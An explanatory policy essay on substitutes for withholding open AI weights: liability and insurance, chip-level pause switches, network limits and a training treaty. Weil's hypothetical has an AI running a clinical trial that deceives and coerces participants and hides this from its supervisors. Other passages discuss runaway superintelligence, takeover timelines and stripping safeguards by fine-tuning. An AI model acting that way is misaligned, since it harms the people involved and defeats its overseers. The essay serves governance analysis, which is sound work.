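# Liability, hardware controls and pause options as substitutes for withholding AI weights

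## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and what is proposed instead

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. People disagree about whether developers should keep publishing their most capable models, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help a thief as well as the bank. Some people think developers should withhold the weights of dangerous models. Some who want models to stay widely available would rather manage misuse by other means, chiefly legal liability, controls in computer chips, and responses tied to a model's measured abilities. Any such measure has to work without recalling published weights, which nobody can do.

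### What a holder can do with a copy

During the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system predicts text well. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares these numbers to dials, and their final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means combining a user's text with the weights in a long series of arithmetical steps. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough hardware can do this without the developer's consent. American laboratories therefore generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, and customers send questions to these "closed" models through an app without possessing them. "Open weight" differs from "open source" because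 a developer can publish the weights and still keep the training data and the history of the model private.

Model weights are files. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), which take up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They fit on one consumer hard drive, and a gigabit internet connection can download them in about three and a half hours. Running a model this large is much harder than storing it. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

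Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without outsiders seeing its inputs or outputs. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Companies fine-tune models to fit a narrow task or their own documents, and this needs far less computing than the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Hedlin writes that users can often do this easily. Anyone with a copy can also pass it on, altered or not, to people the developer has never heard of.

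A developer that publishes its model's weights loses controls over those copies that it has when it alone runs the model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and run a separate filter over questions and answers, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train away the refusals and leave out the filter. It can monitor use of the model on its own computers, but requests to someone else's copy may never leave that person's building. It can also ban accounts, withdraw the model, or replace it overnight with a safer version. Moonshot briefly had the power to withdraw or replace K3. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, the company ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, as Krywko reports, and new customers then had no other way to use it. A week later Moonshot published the weights, which allowed other companies to host K3 even when Moonshot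 lacked capacity.

The controls on a closed service can be evaded. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation, and of switching between access methods to avoid detection. If the accusation is right, Moonshot evaded Anthropic's monitoring for long enough to collect useful training data. But Anthropic could still inspect traffic and close accounts, which a developer cannot do for people running downloaded copies of its model.

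Deleting the files from Hugging Face would stop new downloads from that page but leave every existing copy intact. Releasing a corrected version does not help much either, because anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. As Hedlin puts it, there is no "kill switch". The developer still has the licence, which sets the legal terms on which it offers the files. The licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such a term constrains a large company with a reputation and a legal department, but it has little effect on an anonymous person who has already downloaded the files and intends to break more serious laws.

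### Kimi K3 and the alarm in Washington

Developers had published capable weights for years before Kimi K3. Meta popularised the practice with its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to it in early 2025. K3 came closer than those earlier models to the best American systems. In Moonshot's published results, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within ten days.

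The announcement unsettled investors and led policymakers to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). K3 also revived an earlier effort by parts of the Trump administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays reporting by Axios. On 22 July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling a model that *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) identifies as Claude Fable 5. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of them in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according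 to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter in defence of open weights.

On 27 July Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, wrote that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he reasoned that a ban on Chinese models would do little about the real threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory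 safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Much of the urgency arose because Washington had ten days between the unveiling of K3 and the publication of its weights, and the developer, Moonshot, was in another country. Sanctions might conceivably have changed Moonshot's mind in that time. Once the weights were published, sanctions, chip controls and rules against distillation could affect the next model but not K3. Chip controls may also encourage open release. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that a shortage of computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese laboratories, since publishing the weights lets them draw on hardware that other companies have bought. Chan thinks the shortage only partly explains why they release weights.

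K3 soon lost its lead among models with published weights. By late October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, shared the lead with scores of 32 on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The best closed model scored 58. Moonshot's successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but customers could then use it only as a service. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that anyone could now deploy it independently. The release raised the best score among models with published weights from 32 to 46. K3.1 Pro also beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that is one of the nine tests in the index.

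At the beginning of December, K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the closed frontier. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Most other capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen series.

### AI 2027, d/acc and the argument for slowing down

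Much of the case for substitutes comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who wrote about them in 2025 with a larger danger in mind than misuse of today's models. The background is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, companies build superhuman AI by 2027, and by 2030 the outcome is either something like utopia or the death of everyone, depending on whether the United States slows down at a critical moment. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, the group behind it proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

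Buterin calls his own programme d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes it as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without handing more power to a central authority. Typical examples are cleaner indoor air, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions, and software with fewer flaws. Buterin links defence with decentralization because he thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and that people end up fighting one another or submitting to a protector where it is hard.

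The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said the world could build the defensive technologies that d/acc promotes if it had half a century to prepare, but strong AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three. On that timeline, they argued, someone also has to slow down dangerous technology, through regulation that powerful people will dislike. Buterin conceded that the original d/acc essay had offered no specific strategy for this, and asked what regulation would be worth supporting if the risk were high and the time short.

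Buterin worried that rules tend to fit the technology of the day too closely. For example, SB 1047, a failed Californian bill, covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, or more than 10 million to fine-tune. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, then among the best, for about 6 million. He also worried that governments exempt their own militaries, which he regards as the most likely source of a catastrophe. Liability and a hardware pause seemed to suffer least from these problems, but Buterin called both "only temporary stopgaps", reasoning that within five years a laptop can probably do what takes a supercomputer today.

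Six months later, Buterin answered the scenario directly in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that slowing down superintelligence is still good, because its arrival would be less risky in ten years than in three, and that the least intrusive way to do so probably involves a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also warns against an "open source bad" mentality. Opponents of open weights often assume that defence is hopeless, so safety requires well-meaning people to reach superintelligence first. Buterin replies that defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so it is important for the technology to spread. He does not think this justifies pushing the frontier forward merely because the work is done in the open.

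Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open source becomes more risky, but he and Buterin disagreed about how far behind a defender can safely be. Buterin relies on the world's second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, argues that a six-month lead is probably already too big once progress becomes very fast. Tom Davidson objected in the same discussion that installing physical defences and carrying out a takeover would each take years, which makes a six-month lead look tolerable. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, but supporters of open release have to take a view, because downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months.

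### Three substitutes and where they act

The first substitute is liability, which would make people who use a model, or offer it to others as a service, pay for the harm that results and so give them a reason to take care. The second is a pause switch, which Buterin calls a soft pause. It would be built into data-centre chips and could cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. The third is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a set response must follow.

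Buterin proposed liability and the pause as defences against a runaway superintelligence, which would presumably need a lot of computing power. A criminal with a downloaded model is less dangerous but in some respects harder to reach, so a mechanism that works well against a superintelligence may work badly against the criminal.

How well a substitute works depends largely on where it acts. Before release, it can act on the developer, who still decides what the model learns and whether to publish it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Such a step affects every later copy, although someone with the weights and the right data can try to train the missing skill back in. Amodei's three proposals also act before release.

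After release, a mechanism can act on intermediaries: the websites that distribute the files, the companies that host the model for customers, and the data centres that rent out chips. Regulators can find these businesses, but a holder who already has the files and enough hardware doesn't need them. A mechanism can also act on the holder, through the courts or the holder's own chips. A third option is to protect the potential targets, such as computer networks or people who might catch an engineered disease. Buterin calls this armouring the sheep, as opposed to hunting down the wolves, and its advantage is that nobody needs to know who holds the weights. Kokotajlo is less convinced that it can be the main defence, arguing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armour for everyone is not feasible.

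The three substitutes do not correspond one-to-one with these points. Liability can fall on parties at any point, even the targets, since Buterin would consider making the owners of hacked equipment pay for having left it insecure. A pause switch acts on whoever runs the chips that contain it, whether a developer, a hosting company or a holder with a large enough machine. A capability threshold works on the developer if somebody measures the model before publication. If the measurement comes later, the response has to go through the intermediaries, the holder or the targets.

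## The case for making users and deployers pay for harm

Buterin likes liability partly because it avoids the fault he found in SB 1047. Under a liability rule, the people who would have to pay for harm can choose their own precautions and revise them as the technology changes. He admits that lawsuits do nothing about armies and others who are above the law.

### Why Buterin puts the user first

Buterin would make users liable first, ahead of deployers and developers, because users decide exactly what a model does. The link between how a developer builds a model and what people do with it is often unclear. He also expects user liability to change what companies build, because customers who would have to pay for the damage will want a tool that does what they tell it. He thinks such tools are much less likely to go rogue than autonomous systems with their own goals.

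His other reason, which has more to do with open weights, is that a company liable for everything its customers do will try to control them. It may keep its models closed, demand identity documents, monitor conversations, block whole regions, or quietly agree with a government to cut certain people off. These pressures weaken as liability moves closer to the point of use, and if only the user is liable, a developer has no legal reason to withhold the weights.

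Buterin thinks people overstate the usual objection to user liability, which is that users may be anonymous or have little money, so nobody could pay for a catastrophe. He argues that even if some users are too small to sue, the average customer of an AI developer is not, and those customers will prefer products that give them some assurance against huge claims. But he accepts that somebody with resources must have a reason to take care. He would therefore make deployers and developers liable too, because they are easy to find and have a lot of influence over how safe a model is, though he concedes that this may not do much about open models.

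Buterin proposes a "tax" on control to decide how much to ask of each party. People could build things they do not control, but those who keep control of what they build would have to use some of it, he suggests 20 percent, for purposes set by law. The figure can only be an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure a fifth of a company's control. A hosting company that can read requests and close accounts might have to screen for attempts to make weapons. A developer that has published its weights no longer has such powers, so the tax would require little of it.

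This principle favors open release, but it also rewards a developer for giving up controls that might have prevented harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, takes a stricter view of developers' liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he writes that Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon.

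### Negligence and strict liability

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues that the price of an AI product leaves out some of its costs. A product that OpenAI sells and a customer uses may harm someone who had no part in either decision. Economists call this an externality. If whoever caused the harm has to pay for it, the cost falls on the people making those decisions. A tax works better than lawsuits for pollution, where millions of people each suffer a little, but Weil expects AI harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace to particular systems.

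*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard answer to how much care the law should aim for. Let x be the cost of the care someone takes, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. People should therefore add precautions only as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

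Courts can hold users and deployers liable under negligence, which makes them pay for harm only if they took less than due care, or under strict liability, which makes them pay however careful they were. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. If those who cause harm can pay in full and courts set due care at the right level, both rules lead them to take the same precautions. However, a careful company pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so it may engage in a dangerous activity too often.

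Negligence also depends on the court knowing what due care is. In theory, a judge applies the Learned Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. In practice, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), courts mostly compare the defendant with the industry's best practice. This is a serious weakness for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still impose a large risk. Weil therefore wants strict liability for training and deploying the most advanced systems, which would give their developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody uses yet.

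Many legal scholars also favor strict liability because AI decisions are opaque, which makes negligence hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that they overlook the cost of insurance. Strict liability would greatly increase duplicated cover, and the people it is meant to protect would pay much of the cost. They would be worse off overall unless the gain in safety exceeded that cost. This argument is good for ordinary injuries but weaker for catastrophes, which existing policies largely exclude, so there is little cover to duplicate.

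### When the person responsible cannot pay

Both rules assume that the injurer can pay for the harm. Shavell calls people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so they will take no more care than if the harm were $30,000. The same applies to companies. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

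For AI misuse the gap can be much wider. Suppose one use of a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 10 billion dollars of harm, which makes the expected harm 100,000 dollars. A precaution that removes the risk for 1,000 dollars is clearly worth taking. But a user with total wealth of 50,000 dollars has an expected loss of only 50 cents, and so skips it. A deployer with 5 billion dollars has an expected loss of 50,000 dollars and takes it. If money were their only motive, anyone with less than 100 million dollars in assets would skip the precaution, including nearly all individuals and most small companies. Even the deployer takes too little care, since it would refuse a precaution costing 60,000 dollars, which is less than the expected harm to society.

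Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose the 1,000-dollar precaution removes only a tenth of the risk but is still worth taking because it prevents 10,000 dollars of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company with 500 million dollars would skip it, because it would cut the company's expected loss only from 5,000 dollars to 4,500. Under negligence, the company would take the precaution, because doing so would free it from liability and save the full 5,000. The user with 50,000 dollars skips the precaution under either rule. Strict liability, which Weil prefers, can therefore deter a company of middling wealth less than negligence would, though negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which precaution to require.

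There is evidence that companies take less care when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including one on drilling, that found strong signs of this effect and showed that compulsory insurance can help. How far the effect applies to AI companies depends on their size. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, calculated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a sudden $20 billion bill, which is about the most that any company can insure. Smaller start-ups might well go bankrupt. For the largest companies, Trout thinks overconfidence and the race for market share distort decisions more than any inability to pay.

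One old remedy is vicarious liability, which makes someone else liable along with the injurer. Courts already hold employers responsible for their employees and parents for their children. Shavell says this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Deployers of closed models fit this description well because they are often rich and can see and refuse their customers' requests. The argument for adding deployers to Buterin's list is strongest for the companies that have kept control of their models.

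Weil would let victims sue any company in the chain. If one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, all three may be liable. In most American states, a victim can collect the entire sum from any one of them, which can then recover a share from the others. This protects victims when the deployer can't pay, but it moves the burden towards the developer, where Buterin least wants it. Trout reports a growing consensus among scholars, with many caveats, that developers can prevent harm more cheaply than users or operators can. If so, Buterin's order, which puts users first, is wrong for accidents that start with a defect in the model. It makes more sense for deliberate misuse, which the user knows about and the developer often does not.

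### Weil's damages for near misses

Even the richest company cannot pay for a large enough disaster. If an AI system killed a million people, the company responsible would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' families would get nothing. An even worse disaster might leave no courts to sue in. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

Weil's solution is to make companies pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a company's AI system runs a clinical trial and has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose 100,000 dollars, so ordinary damages total 10 million dollars. The court also finds that using such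 a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing a trillion dollars on average. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars, so each of the 100 participants receives another 20 million dollars in punitive damages.

The system in this example goes wrong by itself. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, another interview with Weil, he treats deliberate misuse separately. The same reasoning could apply to a deployer whose service helped someone try and fail to make a weapon, but a court would have to judge both how the model behaved and how the attempt might have ended.

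American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in such cases. They also hesitate to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil says that state courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement, and that legislatures could act too. He prefers legislation because companies must know about the liability in advance for it to affect what they do.

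A jury may struggle to estimate a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, since experts disagree enormously about such numbers. The award is proportional to the estimate, so if the jury settled on 0.002 percent, the 2 billion dollars would become 20 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how a particular system failed. Individual juries can be wrong, but as long as they are not biased in one direction, a company looking ahead will expect to pay about the right amount.

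I find the comparison with regulators convincing, but the point about averages less so. A company can't pay more than it has, so bankruptcy limits what it pays when a jury sets damages far too high, but nothing makes up the shortfall when a jury sets them far too low. Erratic juries would therefore leave companies expecting to pay too little, even if the awards were right on average.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening, as Weil acknowledges. In the clinical trial, the company created $2 billion of expected harm when it switched the system on, but it pays only if a smaller failure leads to a lawsuit. If that happens one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion for the company's expected payment to equal the expected harm, and few companies could pay that much. Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil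 concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would set the highest damages for failures whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes companies pay before anything goes wrong. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade investors to put up the capital could not deploy the model. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the requirement depends on companies being liable for harm, since otherwise they would have nothing to insure.

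Liability insurance has to be compulsory because people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if an injurer with 30,000 dollars bought 100,000 dollars of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers a person with 100,000 dollars who has a 1 percent chance of causing a million dollars of harm, and so expects to lose 1,000 dollars. If the law requires this person to buy 500,000 dollars of cover, the premium is 5,000 dollars. A precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves 500 dollars on the premium, whereas without insurance it was worth only 100 dollars to this person.

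This works only if the insurer can check whether the customer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and someone with full cover has no financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance can then make things worse. It can also exclude people whose activity is worthwhile but who cannot afford the premium. In the earlier example, a fair premium against 10 billion dollars of harm would be 100,000 dollars, twice what the user owns. The user would have to stop unless the insurer could verify the 1,000-dollar precaution, in which case the premium would fall to almost nothing and the user could go ahead safely.

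According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), insurers currently mostly cannot verify which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. They also fear that one defect in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, which would defeat the purpose of pooling risks. State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for at most 3 percent of the disaster in the example.

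Supporters of compulsory insurance disagree about how to handle losses that nobody will insure. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory cover modelled on nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to insure up to a limit and caps what they owe beyond it. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest AI losses. Weil objects that a cap removes the incentive to prevent harm where the danger is greatest. He thinks a cap made some sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe.

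Trout would require insurance only from the few frontier developers and only for specified catastrophes, with cover of $2 billion or more. Insurers would probably refuse to write such large policies, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. Its members would share an interest in watching one another and paying for safety research. Trout thinks that requiring many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover each would do little good, because insurers would spread their attention over too many customers and have little reason to study the worst risks.

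That disagreement matters for small developers, whom critics of liability often want to protect. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere because the "little guy" should be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits. Trout's version of liability would exempt small developers, and Weil's would require little of those whose models can do little damage. Neither would help a small company that builds a product on somebody else's model. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months' fees, and CSIS finds that such terms push much of the remaining risk onto businesses that cannot absorb it. Making deployers liable without giving victims a claim against the developer would add to that burden.

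Trout notes that people also cannot insure themselves against liability for their own deliberate attacks, and that "insurers will never replace the police". A deployer might still buy cover against a customer's crimes, but its insurer could insist on monitoring and identity checks, which Buterin hoped to avoid by holding users liable first. For users who mean to do harm and have little money to lose, Shavell's remaining remedy is criminal law, because the threat of prison does not depend on their wealth.

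## The case for a pause switch in data-centre chips

Liability and criminal law act on particular people and companies, usually after something has gone wrong, whereas a pause switch would act on all the chips at once, ideally before the worst harm. Buterin says he would choose a pause switch if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He wants to gain one or two years at a critical moment, for example when a nearly superintelligent system has begun doing things that could end in catastrophe. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

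### How the soft pause would work

Manufacturers would put a small trusted component into every AI chip made for industrial use. The component would let the chip keep running only if it received valid digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A digital signature is a number that only someone with a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. If any one of the bodies stops signing, every chip that contains the component stops within about a week, without anyone having to find the chips or send them a command.

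Every chip would accept the same three signatures, so the bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising all. Buterin suggests that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. The bodies then could not give signatures privately to a favoured owner.

Laptops and other consumer devices would not contain the component. Buterin is content to leave 1 to 10 percent of the world's compute running, because stopping the rest would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops or coercing small countries. He also expects any attempt to extend the scheme to consumers to meet resistance, because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance.

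One attraction of the switch is that it would burden developers little until someone used it, whereas a permanent cap on model size would constrain them all the time, even if the danger never came.

Buterin also expects the switch to keep working as the ways people build AI change, unlike the cost thresholds in SB 1047. The quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially early in each new approach, so he thinks cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a struggle with a runaway system. Better algorithms would gradually undo the cut. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, new algorithms would offset a 90 percent cut in about two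 years and a 99 percent cut in about four. It could take longer, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, or less time if AI systems do much of the research. This is compatible with Buterin's aim of a one- or two-year pause, but a much longer pause would need further measures.

His third reason is that a pause switch would also disable ordinary industrial chips bought by an army, whereas a government that orders data centres to close can exempt its own military. Random inspections could check that the chips contain the switch. A country with its own chip factories could still make some chips without it, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limitation of its own proposal. But making such chips secretly is harder than writing an exemption into law, because few factories can make advanced chips.

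### Licences that expire

Most designs for a remote off-switch rely on licences that expire. Petrie and colleagues explain that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block a command to stop. If the owner blocks a new licence, however, the chip shuts down when the current one expires.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a simple version called offline licensing. A regulator signs a small file that identifies one chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. The chip checks the signature, confirms it has not used this licence before, and counts down the cycles as it runs. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until the owner supplies another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2023, about a week. The chip does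 not need an internet connection because the owner can carry the file to it.

A licence of this kind stops all computation on a chip, whatever the owner is doing with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes that regulators count arithmetic operations and issue budgets too small for a large training run. But running a finished model would also use up the budget, unless the chip could distinguish it from training. In a version from the research organisation RAND, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, the same as the deepest cut Buterin has in mind.

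Petrie estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could write the necessary firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) in about six months and install it on chips it had already sold. Judging by Nvidia's documents, the H100 appeared to have the main security features this needs. But firmware offers weak protection against someone with physical access to the chip, and a single flawed release could leave some chips vulnerable indefinitely.

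*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger lock, made of thousands of tiny "security blocks" scattered across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as some of the circuitry for addition. The block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence valid only for that number. Without a recent licence, the block disables the part it controls and the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attacking a computer system usually requires finding only one flaw. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100.

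Buterin's sketch leaves open how chips would reject old signatures. The random numbers stop owners from saving licences for later, but they also let the authoriser refuse a particular chip, which Buterin wants to make impossible. If all chips use the same published signatures, each chip needs another way to tell this week's from last year's. It could record the signatures it has already used, but an owner could keep spare chips switched off and, during a pause, feed them a year's worth of old signatures one week at a time. A tamper-resistant clock with its own battery would prevent this, though it would be another part to build and protect.

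None of the strong versions is ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and placed off-switches in the second-lowest of four categories, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. If off-switches take as long, a decision made now would produce a working pause between 2032 and 2034. By Buterin's own estimate, laptops will by then be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. The switch could still pause whatever still needed a data centre, but it would come too late for models like those of 2026.

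### Guarantee processors and limits on networking

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. It could also verify the chip's approximate location.

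The same hardware could enforce rules, such as blocking any training run above a set size, requiring a licence for certain kinds of work, or halting training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Those in charge could change the rules by updating the firmware, and a chip whose owner skipped the updates would stop working. Such rules make flexHEGs much more precise than the soft pause, which stops weather forecasts as well as dangerous training runs. However, the processor cannot detect whether someone looking for flaws in software means to repair or exploit them.

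Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to govern only the most compute-intensive AI, because determined people will always find some chips without them. They see a possible exception if the hardware encrypts a model's weights so that the model runs only on approved flexHEG chips, with its safeguards in place. This might control even widespread use, and customers could still use the model privately on their own premises. But users would have no access to the weights themselves, so for anyone who wants weights to stay open, this is another way of withholding them.

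The parts of a flexHEG, including secure processors and chips that encrypt their data, exist in some form. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both retrofitting existing hardware and designing new chips. Early versions might use a modified network card and ordinary locks and cameras. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they think a very high standard of physical security could take several years. Ansari groups flexHEGs with off-switches.

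A simpler approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can run many finished models. Under a RAND proposal called the Fixed Set, a chip could communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of authorised chips. One proposed limit for traffic outside the group is a gigabyte per second. Owners could use each group freely but would struggle to join many groups into one large cluster.

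Such a limit would interfere less with ordinary users than an off-switch, but it is becoming less effective. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and Ansari reports that in one project the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has shown that these methods can match the best models, which are much larger. Nor has anyone published an analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other scientific computing. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, the lowest of his categories, though he thinks outside controls on cluster size could come sooner.

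### A treaty against large training runs

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to delay superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

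The treaty would regulate training by the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

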